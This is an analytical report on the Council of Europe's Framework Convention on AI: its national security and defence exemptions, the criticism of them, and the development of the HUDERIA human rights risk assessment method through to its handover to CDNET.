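The EU and the United States swapped roles on national security. Hoxtell found that the United States wanted the treaty to cover it, while the EU side insisted on an exemption. The American officials expected the treaty to become a global standard, and did not want states that respect human rights to exempt themselves in the name of security. They also thought that covering national security would keep out countries such as China, which would not accept the obligations. The worry about such countries joining seems overstated, because existing parties must agree unanimously before an outside state can join.

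The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include national security in the treaty. Those governments regard national security as their own responsibility under the EU's founding treaties, and had also fought to exempt it from the AI Act. The United States eventually accepted that they would not change their position.

The drafts are consistent with this account but not enough to confirm it. The January 2023 draft excluded only national defence. The scope article in the July draft excluded neither defence nor security, and the draft mentioned them only as grounds on which existing law might already permit restrictions. Exemptions for national security appeared in the published text in December, the month of the political deal on the AI Act, but the December draft does not attribute any of its four versions to a state. When Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat for the preparatory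 documents, it told her that they and the states' positions were not public.

Hoxtell's evidence is better for the EU's position than for the American one. A Commission representative described the EU's mandate, and the member states' stance on the AI Act is documented. The claim about the United States rests on two interviews, one with a government negotiator and one with a civil society representative. The second is somewhat credible because civil society groups were otherwise very critical of the United States. The American role is plausible, but the claim needs documentary support.

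The final exemption is also looser than most of the December versions. Three of the four covered only "essential" national security interests, and only "if" the state acted consistently with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The reference to human rights law, which civil society groups count as a success, therefore reads more like an assumption than a condition.

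### The case against the exemptions

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) had opposed a blanket exemption since September 2023. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights already allows states to restrict some rights for national security, provided the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The Conference thought the AI treaty should either use the same test or not mention national security at all.

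One reply was that the European Convention would apply to security agencies anyway. The Conference answered that the Convention would not bind countries such as the United States, Canada or Japan. That is correct, although the explanatory report also lists UN human rights treaties, which can bind states outside Europe. The exemption frees security agencies from the treaty's own requirements, such as documentation and risk assessment, but it does not make unlawful surveillance lawful. As Ævarsdóttir noted, states also do not have to report on their use of the exemption.

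She called the exemption "completely unjustified". She argued that the Council of Europe has full competence over national security and that Convention 108+ covers data processing for security purposes, with exceptions. The EU's difficulty over its mandate therefore did not constrain the Council of Europe itself, although it was a serious obstacle for the negotiators.

The Statute gives the defence exemption a firmer legal basis, but Ævarsdóttir replied that human rights treaties, including the European Convention, do apply to military activities. The Stop Killer Robots campaign warned in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* of a "huge regulatory gap" if both the treaty and the AI Act left out military and security systems, though it accepted that some other rules would still apply.

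The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has to give its opinion before the ministers adopt a treaty. In April 2024 it welcomed the text but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. The draft opinion from Ævarsdóttir's committee called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole" and urged all member states to apply the full treaty to them. She had preferred Option A and would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, but thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise.

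The committee proposed removing the separate defence exemption and letting states restrict the treaty only where necessary to protect their security and defence interests. It also wanted to restore articles from earlier drafts on whistle-blowers, health and the environment, and to add a reference to human review. A month later the ministers adopted the treaty with both the security and defence exemptions intact.

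The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, raised broader objections in March 2024, according to Ævarsdóttir's report. It criticised the draft as so general and "largely declarative" that states would apply it differently, regretted the lack of "red lines" against unacceptable uses of AI, and argued that a treaty limited to public authorities would contradict the CAI's mandate. The Supervisor had representatives in the EU's delegation, so it knew the negotiations well.

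Ævarsdóttir agreed with much of this, but defended general wording as necessary to bring together states with different legal traditions. She expected the Conference of the Parties, regular reports and peer pressure to strengthen the treaty over time. Stoyanova likewise argues that the lack of risk categories makes the treaty more abstract but does not necessarily weaken its obligations. Both arguments depend on what courts and the Conference do later. Neither resolves the objection about red lines, because a state that sees no problem with a practice has no duty to ban it.

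### Three systems under Article 3

Suppose the treaty is in force and a private company uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. If Norway ratifies with its present declaration, it will need measures against discrimination by such tools, a way for applicants to complain, and risk management. The company's duties would come from Norwegian law. In the EU, an applicant would rely mainly on the AI Act, because the EU has chosen to apply the treaty to companies through that act. Ukraine would have to address the risk of discrimination, but could try to do so with voluntary guidance. Its existing human rights obligations would still apply.

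If the same company runs a ministry's system for deciding who receives benefits, it is acting for a public authority, so the whole treaty applies in Norway, Ukraine and the EU, regardless of the declarations. The declarations matter again if the company sells the same software to a private insurer to use in its own business.

If an intelligence service used an AI system to pick out people for surveillance to protect national security, none of the three parties would have to apply the treaty, even if a contractor operated the system. Norway's declaration would not change this, because it concerns private actors and not the security exemption. A person under surveillance would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, other human rights treaties or national law. The treaty would apply if the police used the same system to investigate ordinary burglaries.

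## HUDERIA, the committee's risk assessment method, and the handover to CDNET

Article 16 of the treaty requires states to have measures for assessing AI risks, but it does not specify how to assess them. The CAI wrote a separate method called HUDERIA, which stands for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment. Governments and companies can use this non-binding guide to work out how an AI system could harm people's rights or public institutions, and what to do about it.

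CAHAI had recommended a non-binding model of this kind in 2021. Its policy development group wrote an outline and asked the Alan Turing Institute to turn it into a working method, which David Leslie and five colleagues submitted that September. The CAI adopted a much shorter text, the HUDERIA Methodology, on 28 November 2024. On 5 November 2025 it added the COBRA resources, lists of questions and examples for the first stage of an assessment.

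### The Turing Institute's scoring scheme

In *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*, Leslie's team proposed four linked processes: a preliminary risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, an impact assessment and an "assurance case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a project has met goals such as safety and fairness. The name HUDERIA then referred only to the impact assessment, but the CAI later used it for the whole method.

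The preliminary analysis began with about seventy questions on a system's use, data and design. An answer could reveal a moderate, major or prohibitive risk factor, and a prohibitive one called for steps to prevent the harm before it could happen. The project team then rated the likelihood of forty possible harms. Each harm that might apply received a score, which was the sum of three numbers:

| Variable | Lowest score | Highest score |
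|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the harm | 1 (minor or moderate) | 4 (catastrophic, such as loss of life) |
| Number of people affected | 0.5 (up to 10,000) | 2 (over a million) |
| Likelihood | 1 (unlikely) | 4 (very likely) |

The total, called the risk index number, ran from 2.5 to 10. Up to 5 meant low risk, 5.5 or 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. Teams had to score gravity for the worst case and count everyone the system could affect, directly or indirectly, at full scale.

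Risk analysts commonly multiply severity by probability, but the Turing team added the scores because its categories were roughly logarithmic. For example, each step up in the number of people affected means about ten times as many people, so adding steps is similar to multiplying the underlying quantities. The scheme gave gravity and likelihood twice the weight of the number of people. A catastrophic harm that was only "possible" therefore counted as high risk even if the system affected just a few hundred people.

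Specialists have long criticised scoring schemes of this type, partly because coarse categories can give very different risks the same rating. Leslie's team replied that it had tested its bands and set them cautiously. The score was also provisional: it determined how much consultation and risk management a project needed, and the project team would then reassess the harms with the people affected. This is a fair defence of a first screening, but the proposal contains an arithmetic error. It gives a serious harm that is likely, from a system affecting up to 10,000 people, as an example of high risk, but the formula scores this as 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

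The CAI kept the preliminary analysis, the stakeholder engagement and many of the questions about risk factors. It dropped the formula, the risk bands, the three classes of risk factor and the assurance case. Mitigation planning, which had been part of the proposal's impact assessment, became a separate element.

The CAI also gave probability a larger role. Following UN guidance, the Turing team wanted the full impact assessment to rank harms by severity, with probability a secondary concern at most. In the adopted method, users consider both when they decide which harms to address first, so a grave but improbable harm could rank lower.

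### The four elements

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines the four variables that HUDERIA uses. Scale is the seriousness of a harm. Scope is the number of people affected and how long the effects last. Reversibility is how far those people could return to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one. These three together make up severity. The fourth variable, probability, is the likelihood that the harm will occur.

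The first element, Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), has four steps:

1. In the scoping step, a team with both technical and non-technical members describes the system's purpose, its data and the degree of human involvement. It also identifies who might be affected and who is responsible for what.
2. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a greater chance of harm but not necessarily causes of it. They can arise from the area in which the system will be used, from its design or from the way it is deployed.
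3. Next, the team maps the possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and makes a first estimate of the four variables for each.
4. In the triage step, the team decides whether the project should go ahead and how much further assessment it needs. If harms are insignificant or unlikely, it can stop the assessment there.

A set of "zero questions" helps the team decide whether to go ahead. The team asks whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the system would meet the user's needs, and whether its effects would be fair across groups. It also asks whether the data are good enough, whether there are enough staff and money to control the risks, and how people might misuse the system.

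The second element is stakeholder engagement, which is optional. The team works out who is most at risk and who has least influence over the system. Next, in a step called "positionality reflection", it considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice. It then sets objectives, chooses how to consult stakeholders and carries out the consultation.

The third element, the risk and impact assessment, is mainly for systems that pose significant risks. The team examines how each harm could occur and looks for any it has missed. It then estimates the four variables again in more detail. It has to consider whether some groups would suffer more than others, and whether several systems together could do more damage than any one of them.

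The team then writes a mitigation plan, the fourth element. It should first try to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, to compensate them. The plan assigns responsibilities and, where appropriate, explains how people can obtain a remedy. The team reviews the whole assessment as the system or its surroundings change, until the system is retired.

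The CAI lets users choose how to combine the four variables into a risk level, whether by a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or a qualitative judgement. It only suggests that they consider grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many, and, for democracy and the rule of law, widespread and long-lasting effects.

### A worked example: one benefits model, two risk levels

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from the Council of Europe. A national agency receives housing benefit claims from 400,000 people a year. It wants a model to recommend approval or refusal, with a caseworker confirming every refusal. Two teams assess the model independently.

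Their scoping reports agree. The agency trained the model on ten years of past decisions, and claimants include disabled people and families with children. Both teams find the same risk factors: the system would work in a high-impact area at national scale, and caseworkers used to refuse people with irregular incomes too often. Tests suggest that the model would wrongly recommend refusal for about 8,000 people a year. The teams disagree only when they assess the harm of a wrongful refusal:

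| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Serious: claimants go without money for some weeks | Critical: some claimants fall behind on rent and lose their homes |
| Scope | The 8,000 people with a wrong recommendation | All 400,000 people the model assesses |
| Reversibility | High: a successful appeal brings back pay | Low: back pay does not undo an eviction |
| Probability | Possible: caseworkers will catch many errors | Likely: busy caseworkers will tend to accept the recommendation |

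Both teams are careful, but the first counts the people who might suffer this particular harm, while the second counts everyone exposed to it. They could also disagree about what probability refers to, since a given claimant has about a 2 per cent chance of a wrong recommendation, but some claimants will almost certainly receive one.

If both teams used the Turing formula but kept their own readings, the first would get 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5, a low risk, and the second 3 + 1.5 + 3 = 7.5, a high one. The proposal's counting rules matter more here than the formula, because they would remove most of this gap. If both teams had to assume the worst case and count everyone the system could affect, the first team's score would rise to 3 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.5, and both would report a high risk even though they still disagreed about the caseworkers.

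The agency might drop the project at the zero questions. If the eligibility rules are simple, an ordinary calculator could apply them without learning from biased decisions. If the agency goes ahead, the first team might decide that a few targeted checks are enough and skip the consultation. The second would talk to tenants' groups and disability organisations, and might learn from them that landlords start eviction proceedings before most appeals are decided. The first team lacks this fact, so a low first estimate can prevent a team from finding the evidence that would correct it.

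In the full assessment, the second team would trace how a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction and check whether people with irregular incomes face more errors. Its mitigation plan could avoid much of the harm by letting the model approve claims but never recommend refusal, and having caseworkers decide the rest from scratch. The agency could also test error rates for different groups, speed up appeals and compensate people who had already lost their homes. If parliament later changed the eligibility rules, the training data would no longer match them and the team would have to review its assessment.

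### What legal weight HUDERIA has

HUDERIA is not mandatory and has no legal effect. According to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it is also not intended as an aid to interpreting the treaty. A state can use all of it, part of it or another method to meet its duty to assess risks, as long as it fully meets the treaty's requirements. Completing a HUDERIA assessment therefore does not prove that a state has complied with the treaty.

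The Turing team had intended its framework to help users comply with a binding treaty, but the CAI moved away from that aim. In the preface to the COBRA resources, it wrote that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention", and that the resources are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice. Yet the Committee of Ministers ordered further HUDERIA guidance partly "to support the implementation" of the treaty, in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference* (2025) for the CAI's successor. The two positions are hard to reconcile, although neither makes the method binding.

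The Council has also described the ministers' backing for COBRA in two ways. The formal decision of 25 February 2026 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026) records that the ministers' deputies "took note" of the resources. In a news item of the same date (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026), the Council announced that the ministers had "approved" them. To take note of a document normally means to acknowledge it without endorsing it, so the decision is the safer guide. The difference has no legal consequences for a non-binding text, but it affects how much political support the CAI's successor can claim for it.

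### Who uses it, and does it work?

About 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives attended the Council of Europe's first HUDERIA Academy, a training programme held in Strasbourg on 16–18 June 2025, according to the Council's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*. A similar programme was to take 40 people from 20 local and regional authorities, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities. The Council was also preparing a programme on health with the OECD.

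There are some signs that HUDERIA is used beyond training. In April 2026 several organisations applying for observer status said that they used it or drew inspiration from it, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). South Korea and Egypt said it was important to align national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA. But these are brief statements by applicants, and the report describes no completed assessment of a real system. Attendance figures and expressions of interest cannot show whether an assessment changed a system, stopped a bad project or protected anyone.

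An online platform for sharing experience with HUDERIA, due by 30 June 2027, may provide better evidence. The terms of reference give "successful use cases" in the public sector as an example of what it should collect. A collection limited to successes would not show how often the method fails, or whether teams that use it do better than teams that use something else.

The method's flexibility is also its main weakness. An agency that wants to deploy a system can choose the scoring method, rate the risks itself and decide that it need not consult anyone. The CAI allowed this because it wanted HUDERIA to suit countries and industries with different laws, needs and capacities, and to work alongside existing frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. That is a good reason to let a hospital and a housing office set different thresholds, but a weaker one for having no minimum at all. The CAI allows states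 to fill this gap with more detailed definitions in national law or policy, but HUDERIA does not require them to.

Another difficulty is that users must judge at the triage step whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Leslie's team had warned that weighing costs and benefits in numbers cannot fully capture human rights risks. In the housing example, an agency might set its savings in staff time against the evictions. The CAI provides some protection, because users must separately consider whether the system is incompatible with human rights, and their existing legal obligations still apply. How much this protects people depends on who carries out the assessment, and they may be the same people who want the system.

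Mario Hernández Ramos, who chaired the CAI from September 2024, acknowledged in a statement on the Council of Europe's website that other methods for assessing human rights risks already exist. He argued that HUDERIA adds to them by considering the technology together with its social context and by incorporating the organisation's "entire legal acquis", or whole body of law, especially on democracy and the rule of law. The attention to democracy and the rule of law does add to an assessment of individual rights. But "entire" is too strong, since the CAI describes the references to human rights treaties in the COBRA resources as illustrative.

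### From the CAI to CDNET

Hernández Ramos called HUDERIA "a difficult challenge at all levels" and the main focus of the CAI's work after the treaty. The committee held its last plenary on 3–5 November 2025, and its mandate ended in December with HUDERIA unfinished. Only the Methodology and the COBRA resources were complete.

The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over on 1 January 2026 with a two-year mandate. It has to continue the work on HUDERIA, study trends in the use of AI and help to define the Council's strategy for new technologies. It also promotes the treaty and acts as its custodian until the Conference of the Parties exists, which requires at least three more ratifications. At its first plenary, in April 2026, members had not yet decided whether the committee should deal only with AI. They showed interest in quantum technologies, neurotechnology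 and AI companions, among other subjects.

The leadership stayed much the same. The committee elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the treaty negotiations, as vice-chair. The other seven members of the bureau come from Czechia, Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Leslie returned as an invited expert on HUDERIA, almost five years after his team submitted its proposal.

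CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers, including 24 that had been observers at the CAI. Among them are Homo Digitalis and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had protested against their exclusion from the drafting of the treaty. Türkiye objected to one other applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee first accepted the objection, then reopened the case at the Netherlands' request and postponed the decision. South Korea and Egypt have also asked to become observers.

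Five parts of HUDERIA were still unfinished after the April meeting:

| Part | Deadline | Position after the April 2026 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on stakeholder engagement | End of 2026 | Secretariat to revise the draft, members to examine it in writing |
| Roles and responsibilities in an AI project | End of 2026 | Chair and secretariat to prepare a draft for the next plenary |
| Guidelines for buying AI systems | End of 2027 | Working group set up |
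| Report on compatibility with other frameworks | End of 2027 | Working group set up |
| Templates for documenting an assessment | End of 2027 | Postponed until the other parts are further along |

Some members wanted the stakeholder guidance to focus more on what is distinctive about AI, and there were calls for more attention to people a system affects indirectly. Members also stressed that HUDERIA must be practical for small and medium-sized companies. That will be difficult without the templates, which are likely to be among the last parts to appear.

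CDNET scheduled its second plenary for 21–23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* calendar gives no results, so it is unclear whether the committee adopted the guidance on roles and responsibilities as planned. If it did not, it would have to adopt the text in writing to meet the end-of-year deadline, because the next plenary is in April 2027.
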